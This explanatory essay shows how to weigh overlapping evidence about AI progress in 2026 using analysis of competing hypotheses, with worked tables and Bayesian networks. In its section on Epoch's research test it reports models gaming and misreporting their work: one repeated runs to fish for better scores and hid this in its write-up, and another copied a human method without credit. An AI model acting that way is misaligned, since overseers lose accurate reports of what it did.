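METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published four relevant pieces of work between September and November 2026. Three of them depend heavily on access or information provided by Anthropic.

In its summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) says it relied primarily on information from Anthropic and background from earlier work, especially METR's report from May. The information from Anthropic included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access.

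The summary on Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. The first judgement rested mainly on one test, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could review and edit the text, which also appeared in its system card (the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks). METR explains all this in a note at the top of the page, which makes the source check easy.

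Four days earlier, METR had published a longer assessment of AI research at Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives its main conclusion in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. After three months inside the company, METR found that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, and that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. One of the models assessed, "Model 3 Early", is the same version of Mythos 5.2 that METR covered in its summary. A forecaster who cites the system card, the summary and the assessment could therefore be counting the same model version three times. The assessment is the one to use because it draws on much more internal information.

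METR's fourth publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers METR's evaluations of public models. These evaluations depend less on what a company chooses to disclose, but they share methods with METR's other work. If METR's tasks no longer separate the strongest models well, every conclusion that depends on those tasks becomes less reliable.

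### One factor behind many benchmarks

A large set of benchmarks can contain surprisingly little information, because a model that does well on one tends to do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single factor, interpreted as general capability, explained about 80% of the variation in publicly available models' scores, and three factors explained about 97%. Epoch AI uses the same regularity in its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 40 benchmarks into one number per model. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) also found a second pattern that set Anthropic's models apart, which was that they were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at mathematics and at interpreting images.

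The 80% figure can go straight into the effective-number formula. If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, the main factor's share of the variation is *s* = (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, so the formula becomes

m = 1 / s

With *s* = 0.8, any number of tests is worth 1.25 independent ones. For eight tests, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77 between each pair.

This discount is usually too harsh because it treats general capability as an error, when accurate tests of general capability should agree. The discount is appropriate when the forecaster wants to know something other than a model's overall capability, such as whether it can do original research. The difference between being good at tests and being good at research is then an error that affects every benchmark.

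If this gap varies between models as much as the quirks of any single test do, the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 212 benchmarks give as much information about research ability as 2.0 independent measurements. If the gap has a quarter as much variance as the quirks, the correlation is 0.2 and the benchmarks are equivalent to 4.9 independent measurements. Hong's results suggest that the gap is not negligible for office work, since the two models that top Epoch's Capabilities Index fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

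The 80% figure also comes from comparing weak models with strong ones. Among the few leading models, differences in general capability are smaller and particular strengths matter more, as the conflicting rankings of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 show. A forecaster comparing those two shouldn't discount a second benchmark as heavily.

### Mathematical proofs

AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

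On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of blowup in the Navier-Stokes equations without any outside force. Terence Tao noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) that they relied heavily on AI. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the related Euler equations.

Two more results came in December. Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of statistical predictions about number-theory objects called class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes a team of agents that used an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Two days later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces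 that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

The proofs of these theorems have a good deal in common as evidence about AI, which is mostly what a forecaster wants from them. OpenAI produced two of them. The companies also chose which problems to attempt and which results to announce, and a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. Patel even describes OpenAI's stream of mathematical results as "side quests" to promote its next models. These shared origins hardly affect whether the theorems are true, because computers checked the main results and a valid proof does not need a second one to confirm it.

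All the results also come from a field in which a computer can check the answer. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. If a forecaster wants to know whether AI can do research in which no one can easily check the answer, more proofs of the same kind won't answer that question, just as more informants confirming that a machine was purchased wouldn't show what it was for.

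### Was OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof independent?

Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing about the unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and OpenAI says Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science and *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (KDnuggets, 2026) report both sides.

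There are two possible channels, and evidence about one does not settle the other. An idea could have spread by word of mouth, since someone can learn that a method looks promising without seeing the work. OpenAI's denial that it saw the work doesn't rule this out. Alternatively, the prompts could have reached the model through its training data. OpenAI's records should settle that if they show when the training data ended and whether it included the tool's logs.

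The statements are weak evidence because each side would probably make the same statement whether or not it was true, as Iraq would have about its aluminium tubes. Buckmaster stands to gain credit, OpenAI stands to lose credit and its customers' trust, and Alpöge works for a competitor of OpenAI. Dated drafts, messages and the agents' logs would be far more diagnostic.

The answer affects what we can learn about AI from the proof. Suppose OpenAI's agents had a 60% chance of success, with or without a tip about the method, if AI agents can find the central idea of a hard proof without help. If AI agents can't, suppose the chance was 10% without a tip and 40% with one. The likelihood ratio is then 6 without a tip and 1.5 with one. A forecaster who puts the probability of a tip at 50% under either hypothesis would get a ratio of 60% to 25%, or 2.4. An unresolved dispute therefore makes the proof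 much weaker evidence of originality, though it doesn't reduce the proof's mathematical value.

OpenAI's proof could also have influenced Buckmaster and Alpöge, who published ten weeks later and had time to study it. Their result is stronger, but a forecaster should look into what each team knew before treating the two as separate discoveries that blowup is possible.

### Tests of whether AI can do AI research

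*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that controlled for this problem. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a better way to train AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

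GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it also slowed training down. The figure was 15% when adjusted for speed and limited to changes within the scope of the task. Fable 5 made no real progress, with a figure of 2% in Owen's full report (2026). Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned it in its write-up. So an agent's account of its own experiment is not a second source on whether the experiment worked.

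Epoch then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. It had searched for "SDPO" in the code that Epoch gave it. Much of the improvement came from the human-written paper, but a forecaster who saw only the scores might conclude that AI had become more inventive in a few months. The newer results are some evidence of how well the models can carry out a known idea, though the models did not match the original.

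The two original scores aren't two independent findings either. Epoch tested both models on the same task, and if SDPO is unusually hard to rediscover, both would have failed for that reason.

A second team reached a similar conclusion with different methods. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies of research without easily checkable answers. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished questions, but the researchers who originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Epoch used a numerical score and the second team used expert judges, so a mistake in one study is unlikely to carry over to the other. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than a second score on Epoch's task would be.

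Both teams assumed that agents should work without human help. Researchers in AI companies work alongside their agents, and METR's assessment of Anthropic is about how much this speeds them up. AI can speed up research substantially without being able to do it alone, so METR's finding doesn't contradict the other two.

### Forecasts that repeat the evidence

In an essay on 13 November 2026, Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He called progress in mathematics "a really important update" and cited the Navier–Stokes proof, METR's assessment of Anthropic, and two reports by AI companies about themselves. OpenAI found that AI coding use by its heaviest users among researchers rose from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. Anthropic reported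 that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February.

A forecaster who has already counted these findings shouldn't count Patel's conclusion as a further item. The essay does add the argument that AI companies mainly care whether a new training method works, not why, so the kind of persistent trial and error that produced the proofs should be even more useful to them than to mathematicians. The forecaster should judge that argument on its merits. The November blowup proof and the December results came out after the essay, so they are new.

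Patel's audience also heard about the same OpenAI result in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), a September podcast in which Patel and an OpenAI researcher discussed Navier–Stokes and what progress in mathematics implies for automated AI research. The company's announcement, its employee's interpretation and the interviewer's forecast therefore all draw on one proof.

People can also share reasoning before they publish. Thomas Larsen, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others, helped with significant parts of Patel's essay. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the probability that AI would surpass any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Kokotajlo's and Patel's views may therefore be less independent than they look. In the same debate, the researcher Ege Erdil put the probability at around 20%, despite having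 access to much the same public evidence.

Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), by Jack Clark of Anthropic, is a similar case. Clark cites METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, and the latest figure is for an Anthropic model. A forecaster should count these numbers once, under METR. They are separate evidence from the Remote Labor Index, however. 新智元 reports that the idea behind METR's measure, that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, did not hold for the index's freelance projects.

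FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts on AI questions, estimated about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind or another company would report crossing a threshold for automating AI research by late 2027. It used Google DeepMind's published document on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which listed the relevant thresholds as not reached. Google DeepMind therefore supplied some of the evidence for the forecast and may also decide its outcome. Even if the forecast is an excellent guide to what companies will announce, it could be a poor guide to what their models can do.

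A single estimate can also appear in several sources. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows AI development. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this from Patel's summary of an interview, and Christiano had given three lectures on the same theme. A forecaster who comes across several of these still has only one person's estimate.

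Older surveys avoid this problem because their respondents can't have been repeating evidence from 2026. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a 2023 survey in which almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. But that survey is three years out of date, and its respondents had all seen the same developments up to 2023, including the sudden success of ChatGPT. If their errors had a correlation of even 0.2, the whole survey would be worth about five independent opinions.

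### The evidence in groups

The table sorts the items by what they share. Some groups also overlap, as the third column shows.

| Item | Shared origin | Link to other groups | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2's scores on Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index | One model, one announcement, the same test makers | Outside testers use a version of the same exam | Anthropic's disclosures |
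| METR's summaries on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and its assessment of Anthropic | Access and information from Anthropic | METR's methods | Anthropic's disclosures |
| Anthropic's figure for work led by Claude | Anthropic's own records | None found | Anthropic's disclosures |
| Artificial Analysis's index, and METR's tests of public models | Publicly available models | Exam questions, METR's methods | Outside capability tests |
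| July results on the Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety's projects and graders | Same index as Anthropic's 41.3% | Outside capability tests |
| Epoch's tests on its own office work | Epoch's tasks and standards | Same organisation as the SDPO test | Epoch's tests |
| Epoch's SDPO test | One task; newer models had probably seen the answer | Assumes agents work alone | Epoch's tests |
| Case studies of open-ended research | Two research questions, with expert judges | Assumes agents work alone | Separate research test |
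| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes and Poincaré results | One company's choice of problems and announcements | Possible influence from Buckmaster and Alpöge | Mathematical proofs |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge's Navier–Stokes proof | Mathematicians working with AI | Possible influence from OpenAI's proof | Mathematical proofs |
| Google DeepMind's Cohen–Lenstra result | Internal Gemini 4 model, with expert guidance | Same field, with checkable answers | Mathematical proofs |
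| Views of Patel, Brown, Clark and Mowshowitz | Proofs, METR's work and company reports | Repeat evidence listed above | Count the arguments only |
| FutureSearch's forecast | Google DeepMind's document on its own model | A company's report may decide the outcome | Count the arguments only |
| Estimates by Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil | Much the same public evidence | Larsen worked with both Kokotajlo and Patel | Count each person once, at most |
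| 2023 survey of AI researchers | What researchers knew in 2023 | None with the 2026 findings | Older opinion |

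## How does analysis of competing hypotheses work on AI evidence?

A forecaster who has grouped the evidence by origin still has to decide which explanation it favours. Richards Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to help intelligence analysts do this on particularly difficult problems. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he writes that most analysts start with the answer they suspect is right and check whether the evidence fits it. If it does, they stop looking, although the same evidence may fit other answers just as well. ACH is meant to break this habit by having analysts compare all the reasonable answers. They do so in a table because few people can keep several hypotheses and all the evidence in mind at once.

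### Heuer's eight steps

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Include assumptions, and anything that should have happened if the hypothesis were true but has not.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time and rate how consistent that item is with each hypothesis.
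4. Reword, add or combine hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column and draw tentative conclusions, trying to disprove hypotheses rather than prove them.
6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on, and consider what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not only the likeliest.
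8. Name future events that would show that the conclusion needs to change.

Heuer thought step 3 was perhaps the most important, because it shows which evidence is diagnostic. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can tell little about which illness it is. Fable 5.2's score on Humanity's Last Exam would likewise be unsurprising if the model had broad ability, if it were good only at questions with fixed answers, or if some of the questions had leaked into its training data. A forecaster choosing among these explanations should delete the score at step 4, however impressive it is. Heuer advises keeping deleted items in a separate list, as a record of what the analyst considered.

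Heuer also warns that a hypothesis without evidence is unproven, not disproved. In 1998 US intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer argues that analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see any signs if India were hiding its preparations. AI forecasters should ask a similar question before writing that there is no evidence of AI doing original research. Some of the strongest models are available only inside the companies that made them, so outsiders might see very little evidence even if AI were doing such research.

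### Why only the minuses count

At step 5, the analyst looks mainly at the minuses. The hypothesis with the fewest is probably the most likely. Heuer argues that the pluses matter far less because anyone can make a long list of evidence that fits almost any sensible hypothesis, whereas clear evidence against one is hard to find.

A common version of ACH uses a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and adds up only the negative ratings. Suppose five items of evidence have these ratings:

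| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | ACH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Hypothesis B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Hypothesis B ranks first, even though four of the five items fit A very well and have little to do with B. If each point on the scale meant that the evidence was twice as probable, the evidence would favor A by 64 to 1.

Heuer's argument for ignoring pluses works when every hypothesis has them. It fails here because the first four items fit A much better than B, which makes them diagnostic. The rule is based on the scientific idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. That idea suits universal claims, since a single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but it suits claims about particular events less well. Hardly any single finding could refute the claim that AI has broad ability, so a forecaster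 needs to weigh evidence on both sides.

The word "consistent" is ambiguous too. An analyst might take it to mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, or that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, and these probabilities can be very different. The table also has no place for how likely each hypothesis was beforehand. Heuer called the count a rough ranking and left the decision to the analyst, who should add whatever is missing if the result looks wrong. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to analysts who simply accept the totals.

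### A table for the AI gains of 2026

Suppose a forecaster wants to know what best explains the AI gains of 2026 and considers three hypotheses:

- **Broad ability:** AI systems have gained abilities that carry over to open-ended work.
- **Checkable tasks:** the gains are concentrated where a computer can check the answer.
- **Inflated scores:** tests and announcements make the systems look much more capable than they are.

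ACH needs mutually exclusive hypotheses. Since the truth could be a mixture, each hypothesis here is a claim about the main explanation. The ratings below are illustrative, and another forecaster might reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | Broad ability | Checkable tasks | Inflated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OpenAI's Poincaré result | 1 | 1 | −1 |
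| Google DeepMind's Cohen–Lenstra result | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Failure to match a human method in Epoch AI's research test | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding activity up by as much as 180%, software releases by 30% | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum of the negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **−3** |

The mathematical results count against the inflated-scores hypothesis because computers checked the main theorems. The Remote Labor Index counts against the checkable-tasks hypothesis because people must judge whether a freelance project is good enough. Epoch's test counts against the broad-ability hypothesis because inventing a training method is fairly open-ended work.

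The last row comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which combined work records for more than 100,000 software developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with data on their AI use to estimate how output changed with each generation of tools. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% once interactive coding agents were added, and 180% with autonomous agents. The gains were smaller further down the production process, at 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. The study also found a moderate rise in the number of new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

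On these ratings, checkable tasks comes first, broad ability second and inflated scores last. But the three mathematical results belong to one group of related evidence. If the forecaster merges them into one row, the ranking changes:

| | Broad ability | Checkable tasks | Inflated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics as three rows | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Mathematics as one row | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The inflated-scores hypothesis has moved from last place to a tie for first, which makes no sense. An AI system that was much weaker than it looked would almost never solve a famous open problem with a proof that a computer could verify. One such proof nearly rules out the hypothesis, and removing two similar rows does not make the proof less convincing. The error is the rating of −1, which treats a verified proof as no stronger than a debatable inference from software releases. In the original table,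 the duplicates happened to make up for this rating, which was far too weak.

A stronger rating helps only a little, because changing the merged row to −2 just ties inflated scores with broad ability for last place. *ACH0* (Good, Shrager and colleagues, 2004) describes software, developed with Heuer, that also lets analysts give each item a low, medium or high weight. A highly inconsistent item with a high weight counts −4, which would put inflated scores last again, but four ordinary inconsistencies against another hypothesis would offset it.

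The software's other scoring method has the same problem. In the mildest of its three versions, it multiplies a hypothesis's score by 0.85 for an ordinary inconsistency and by about 0.52 for the most serious kind, then scales the scores to add up to 100%. With the merged row at the most serious rating, the inflated-scores hypothesis would still get 25%, or 21% in the harshest version. Even in that version, a single item can have a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.7 against a hypothesis. Good and colleagues warned users not to mistake the percentages for the results of a detailed probability model.

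### Probabilities instead of ratings

Heuer suggested a better option for some cases. For each cell, the analyst can ask how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. These are illustrative answers for the AI table:

| Evidence | Broad ability | Checkable tasks | Inflated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each mathematical result | 40% | 80% | 1% |
| Remote Labor Index | 80% | 20% | 50% |
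| Failure in Epoch's research test | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Coding and software releases | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the first table, mathematics fitted both broad ability and checkable tasks, so it did not help to distinguish them. However, its probability differs between the two hypotheses. If AI's gains are concentrated in checkable tasks, a forecaster should expect famous proofs by the end of 2026. Such proofs are less likely if gains of the same overall size are spread across many kinds of work. The likelihood ratio for each result is therefore 2 in favour of checkable tasks.

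The software study previously counted against broad ability, but its ratio is now 1. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between coding and releases to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. In the standard formula for combining such inputs, with equal weights, multiplying AI's contribution by 2.8 raises output by only 24%, and no increase in AI alone could raise it by more than 26%. Releases could therefore lag behind coding even if AI were good at open-ended work, as long as people still decided what to build and when to release it. A forecaster might object that a broadly able AI would take over those decisions too. That would give a ratio somewhat above 1, but the study appeared in May 2026, so it does not cover the models released that autumn.

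This changes the count as well. Without the −1 for software releases, all three hypotheses tie at −1 in the merged table.

Starting from even odds, the comparison between checkable tasks and broad ability is as follows if every item is independent:

2 × 2 × 2 × 1/4 × 3 = 6, or 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

If the three mathematical results are really one item, it is

2 × 1/4 × 3 = 1.5, or 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

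Removing the duplicates turns a fairly confident conclusion into a slight preference for checkable tasks, but this time the inflated-scores hypothesis remains unlikely. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely and mathematics counts once, the probabilities are 59% for checkable tasks, 39% for broad ability and 2% for inflated scores. A single proof is enough to keep the probability of inflated scores low because the table now records how strong the proof is.

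Step 6 is to look for the judgements that matter most, and the ratio of 3 for Epoch's test is one of them. Epoch scored the models' training methods by computer, so a critic could say that this was a checkable task and that failure is evidence against both hypotheses. But each check required a training run and the scores varied by chance, so the feedback was far slower and less reliable than a proof checker's. If the forecaster accepts the critic's point and changes the ratio to 1, double-counting the mathematics evidence changes which hypothesis is ahead. The odds are 2 to 1 in favour of broad ability when mathematics counts once, and 2 to 1 in favour of checkable tasks when it counts three times.

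The Remote Labor Index matters almost as much. It is the only item here that favours broad ability, and the latest figure comes from Anthropic. If differences in grading or scaffolding made the result less informative, raising its ratio from 1/4 to 1/2, the odds for checkable tasks would double from 1.5 to 3.

For step 8, the forecaster could list a repeat of Epoch's test as a future observation to watch for, using a new human-designed method that the models have not seen. Suppose a newer model would have a 40% chance of matching the method if AI had broad ability and a 10% chance if its gains were mostly in checkable tasks. Another famous proof would hardly change the odds that the gains are mostly in checkable tasks, but success on this test would cut them from 1.5 to 0.375, or from a probability of 60% to 27%.

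### Rows that depend on one another

Heuer's eight steps do not include checking whether two rows of evidence repeat each other. Step 4 removes evidence that fits every hypothesis, but it keeps duplicates of diagnostic items, because they are as diagnostic as the originals. Analysts rate one row at a time, so they can easily miss the repetition. An analyst can rate each mathematical result correctly and still get the total wrong, because no cell records the overlap between rows. Good and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that both of their scoring methods assume independent evidence, and that entering dependent items could produce misleading guidance.

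The simplest fix is to merge rows that share an origin already identified, before rating them. A forecaster should do this before seeing the totals, to avoid merging only the evidence for hypotheses they dislike. Merging needs no software, but it can only count partly overlapping results as the same result or as separate ones. Three such results provide more evidence than one result but less than three independent ones.

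Bayesian networks can handle partial overlap. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows link uncertain things, with a table of probabilities for each one given whatever points to it. In *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005) showed how to turn an ACH table into a two-layer network, with arrows running from the hypotheses to the evidence. They pointed out that such a network cannot represent a link between two items of evidence that remains once the hypothesis is known. They considered this limitation particularly serious for rumours and deception, and added intermediate nodes to address it.

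For the mathematical results, a network needs only three nodes:

**main explanation → skill at mathematics → problems solved**

The middle node is whether AI systems are good enough at mathematics to solve famous problems. Suppose the probability of this is 80% if AI's gains are mostly in checkable tasks and 40% if AI has broad ability. Suppose also that AI has a 50% chance of solving each of three problems if it has the skill and a 1% chance if it does not. The probability of one particular problem being solved is then

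- checkable tasks: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.402
- broad ability: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.206

which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.95. For all three, the 0.5 and the 0.01 are cubed, and the ratio rises only to 2.00. The first proof makes it almost certain that AI has the skill, so further proofs have little left to show. No number of proofs can push the ratio above 2, which is all that complete certainty about AI's mathematical skill would be worth.

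Now suppose that AI without the skill still has a 20% chance of solving each problem, perhaps because expert mathematicians guide it. A single proof is then weaker evidence of skill, and repetition becomes more useful:

| Chance of solving a problem without the skill | Ratio for one proof | Ratio for three, using the network | Ratio for three, if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95 | 2.00 | 7.43 |
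| 20% | 1.38 | 1.85 | 2.60 |

Merging the rows is almost exactly right in the first case. In the second, merging would discard some information, but treating the proofs as independent would still overstate the evidence they provide.

Good and colleagues defended simple scoring because analysts seldom have the many conditional probabilities that a full model requires. To allow for every possible dependence among the six items in the AI table, a forecaster would need 63 probabilities for each hypothesis, or 189 in all. A network that adds only the node for mathematical skill needs 18, the same as the number of cells in the original table. This smaller network is adequate only if the forecaster has found the right link. If the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's test also had something important in common, the network would not account for it.

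Software cannot supply the numbers either. Valtorta and colleagues proposed an automatic conversion that gives an item the same starting probability, one in seven if there are seven items, whether the analyst marked it plus or minus. They stressed that this was only a first value for analysts to refine, and they had not yet tested the method in real intelligence work. Their system could also calculate which further evidence would be most useful, which helps with step 8.

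*Structuring and analyzing competing hypotheses with Bayesian networks for intelligence analysis* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) applies the same idea to the 1984 Rajneeshee bioterror attack, in which members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes later software that helps groups of analysts build Bayesian networks together. Group work is useful for AI evidence because someone who knows how a benchmark works may notice a link that a mathematician would miss, and vice versa.

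### Subjective logic

A single probability does not show how much evidence is behind it. Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, dealt with this by splitting each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A separate base rate is the probability that the analyst would give with no evidence at all. The overall probability is

probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

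With a base rate of 50%, seven observations for a claim and one against give a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2, for a probability of 80%. With 79 observations for and 19 against, the probability is also 80%, but the uncertainty is only 0.02. A forecaster who used this method would show that a result from eight freelance projects is less certain than one from 98.

Pope and Jøsang also clarify what "consistent" should mean. When evidence is a sign of the hypothesis, the analyst judges how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. In an example they borrow, inspectors detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. The gas can come from a nuclear enrichment programme, but oil companies also use it to test pipelines for leaks, and an analyst who asks only how likely enrichment is given the gas may forget the pipelines. When evidence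 could cause the hypothesis to be true, the analyst should ask how likely the hypothesis is with and without that evidence. Most AI test results are signs. A company's decision to train its models mainly on problems with checkable answers would be a cause, because it would tend to concentrate the models' abilities on such problems.

The software uses these answers to calculate how diagnostic each item is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Analysts no longer have to guess this separately, and they can see whether an item that is useless for distinguishing among all the hypotheses is useful for distinguishing between two of them.

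For events that can happen only once, Pope and Jøsang recommend giving every hypothesis the same base rate and entering any reason for favouring one as evidence. This prevents analysts from counting the same evidence in both the base rates and the table. For example, a forecaster might start out favouring checkable tasks because of the Navier–Stokes proof, then enter the proof in the table as well. However, equal base rates depend on how the analyst divides up the hypotheses. Splitting the inflated-scores hypothesis into "leaked questions" and "lenient graders" would raise its combined starting probability from a third to a half.

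Subjective logic does not solve the problem of dependent rows. Analysts judge each item as if they knew nothing about the others, and the software then combines the results with an operation designed for independent beliefs. Suppose three reports repeat the same eight observations, seven for a claim and one against. The software would count 21 observations for the claim and three against. The uncertainty would fall from 0.20 to 0.08 and the probability would rise from 80% to 85%, although nobody had observed anything new. The duplicates mostly distort the measure of uncertainty, which is the main reason for using the method. A forecaster would still have to merge them first.

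### Published uses on AI questions

Published ACH tables on AI questions are rare. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) noted that structured analytical techniques, though often used in other fields, were "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment". For risks where waiting for clear evidence could leave society unprepared, it recommended a broad set of methods, including scenario planning, threat modelling and event trees, which map the possible consequences of an initial failure. It also called for structured assessments that combine evidence into a safety case, a developer's argument that its system is safe. A safety case starts from the conclusion the developer wants to reach, so ACH would be a natural way to compare that conclusion with rival hypotheses.

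Some researchers are instead giving the technique to AI. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models generate hypotheses, describes ACH to them along with other analytic methods such as assumption checks and what-if analysis. A forecaster could similarly have a model fill in an ACH table on AI progress. All the ratings would then come from one source, and asking the model again would not provide an independent check.

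## Do these techniques improve judgement when tested?

Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH) calls the technique a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Later trials have mostly failed to support this. People who use ACH seem to get better at telling which evidence matters, but their conclusions are usually no more accurate than those of people who work in their own way. Applying simple arithmetic to analysts' answers afterwards has helped much more. Few experiments have dealt with overlapping evidence, and in one that did, ACH users counted the same information twice.

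### The battleship trial

In an early experiment by Folker (1999), ACH helped intelligence analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) used a longer problem to test whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Twenty-four employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, were asked to explain a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The US Navy had three hypotheses: a crewman had rammed bags of gunpowder into the gun too hard, static electricity had set them off, or the gun captain had planted a device. The participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the hypotheses after each round. The early rounds favoured ramming and sabotage, and all the evidence against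 any hypothesis came later. Half the participants filled in an ACH table as they read, and the others did so only at the end.

Participants gave more weight to evidence that fitted their current belief, though they still recognised when evidence contradicted it. ACH reduced this bias only among participants who had never been analysts. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, note that the experienced participants were less biased to begin with, so ACH had less to correct. The trial also had only 12 experienced participants, split between two conditions, which is too few to show much about analysts in general. It couldn't test whether ACH leads people to the right answer, because nobody knows what caused the explosion.

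### Fifty analysts and four tribes

A later trial used a problem whose answer the researchers could calculate. They randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to two groups. One group had half a day of training in ACH and had to follow its eight steps. The other group could work however it liked and had the training afterwards.

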